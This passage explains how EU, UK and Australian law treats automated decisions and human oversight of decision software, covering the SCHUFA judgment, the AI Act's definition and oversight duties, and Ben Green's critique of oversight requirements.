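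In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited organizations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result and then claiming that the decision was not "solely" automated. According to the judgment, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

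The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough that SCHUFA's automatic calculation of the score could itself be an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, even though the bank made the final decision.

The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain it but would generally lack the information to do so.

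Under this judgment, a program's output is not necessarily advice just because a person reviews it. A credit score could still be the decision, even when a bank employee must approve every refusal, if the bank draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could therefore be a decision at one lender and only advice at another.

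How often people follow a program's recommendations is not enough to show whether it is giving advice or making the decisions. Suppose a program recommends refusing 1,000 applications and is right about 990 of them. A careful reviewer who corrects all ten errors will follow 99 percent of the recommendations, while one who never opens a file will follow 100 percent. To tell them apart, a court would need to know how much time they spent, what other information they used and why they rejected any recommendations.

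It is also less clear how the judgment applies when one organization both runs the program and makes the final decision. A benefits agency that does both can explain its own rules, so the gap that worried the court is smaller.

### Which rule-based systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The software must operate with some autonomy and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Many expert systems seem to fit that description, but the same passage includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge.

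The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) largely resolve the conflict for classic expert systems. They name early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI and say that an expert system is independent enough if it can produce a recommendation on its own from input a person provides. MYCIN would therefore be an AI system under the guidelines, though only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, supports this reading by giving expert and knowledge-based systems their own code in a list of the kinds of AI an approved inspection body may assess.

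The guidelines exclude programs that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimization. They also exclude basic data processing; Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* gives Excel formulas and database queries as examples. Two other exclusions cover systems based on classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program, and simple prediction systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule.

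In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to the last exclusion because it removes some systems on account of their performance, even though they technically use machine learning. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), which discusses the draft, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and says they magnify the contradiction in the preamble.

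These exclusions create awkward cases in public administration. A benefits office could put a rule about income and household size into a spreadsheet formula, or into an expert system that combines it with other rules. Both might calculate the same award and make the same mistake about an unusual household, but under the guidelines, probably only the expert system would count as AI.

Robodebt's income averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so in Europe it would probably count as basic data processing and fall outside the AI Act, despite the harm it did. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data by any method, so it does not have this gap.

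### Oversight of high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's requirements for particular systems apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 6 of the Act also makes an exception for some limited forms of advice. A system with a listed sensitive use may avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It can qualify if it is intended to improve the result of work that a person has already completed, which might cover some critiquing systems. But the exception is not available to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their finances or health, as many credit and benefits programs do.

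*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. This duty applies in addition to requirements on matters such as accuracy and record-keeping. In the United States, by contrast, letting professionals review a program's advice can help exempt the program from medical device regulation.

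The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy because telling Skitka's participants to verify the computer's instructions made no difference to their errors. The article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a software company cannot control how many files a benefits office gives each caseworker.

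Article 26 places part of the duty on organizations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most uses, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka found that adding a partner did not reduce errors, but the pairs in her study worked together. Separate checks may work better if the two people do not tend to miss the same errors.

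None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, the rules start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

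A bank could therefore keep using an old expert system for credit decisions without meeting Article 14, as long as it did not significantly change the system's design. This may lead to disputes, because people maintain expert systems by editing their rules. Updating an income limit would probably not count as a significant change, but adding new grounds for refusal might.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

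The United Kingdom relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions in February 2026, when new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR. Organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

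The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organizations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. This definition should make it harder to present a routine signature as human review. But the classification matters less now because organizations can usually make solely automated decisions. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

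Human intervention on request helps only those who ask for it, so even a reviewer who is good at correcting errors can make little difference to the total number of wrong decisions. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 people. If ten of them ask for a review and the reviewer corrects eight of those refusals, 92 people are still wrongly refused.

Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted this at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change to the Privacy Act, effective December 10, 2026, will require organizations covered by the Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information.

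The disclosure duty covers programs that make a decision alone and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. An organization therefore can't avoid disclosure just by having an employee sign the result. But the change does not give people a right to human review. A general description also might not have exposed the flaw in Robodebt, because the department could have disclosed that it used tax and employment data to identify overpayments without mentioning that it averaged people's income.

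### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that policymakers have not examined this assumption (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). He surveyed 41 such policies, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Algorithmics* (2022). In his view, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them.

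If Green is right, a requirement for human oversight can do harm. An agency can use the reviewer's presence to justify a faulty program, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability when it fails. The Polish employment offices came close to this, since their advisors' power to override the algorithm was often only formal. Green made a similar point about human review of account bans at Google. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases.

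Green would make institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

People's ability to review advice depends on the task and the working conditions. The child maltreatment hotline workers and the intensive care physicians, for example, often resisted wrong advice. A law could therefore require conditions that help people review advice well. The AI Act partly does this by requiring that overseers have training, authority and support.

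Human review can add information that a file lacks, as well as catch errors in it. A caseworker can ask for a missing payslip or listen to an applicant whose household does not fit the program's categories and who may know exactly what the model has left out. In the cases it covers, Article 22's right to contest a decision protects the applicant's chance to supply this information, even if most routine reviewers would have approved the program's result.

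Institutional oversight can fail too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but an official misled the investigation and the program continued. A democratic review could also approve a bad program if the agency concealed a flaw or the public did not understand the rules.

These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not remove the need for agencies to show that human oversight works, as Green demands. His proposal covers government algorithms, but the FDA could apply the same requirement to its fourth criterion by asking developers to test physicians on both right and wrong recommendations. Such tests would cost money, and hospitals would have to repeat them under their own conditions because a result from a quiet office would not predict performance in an overcrowded hospital.
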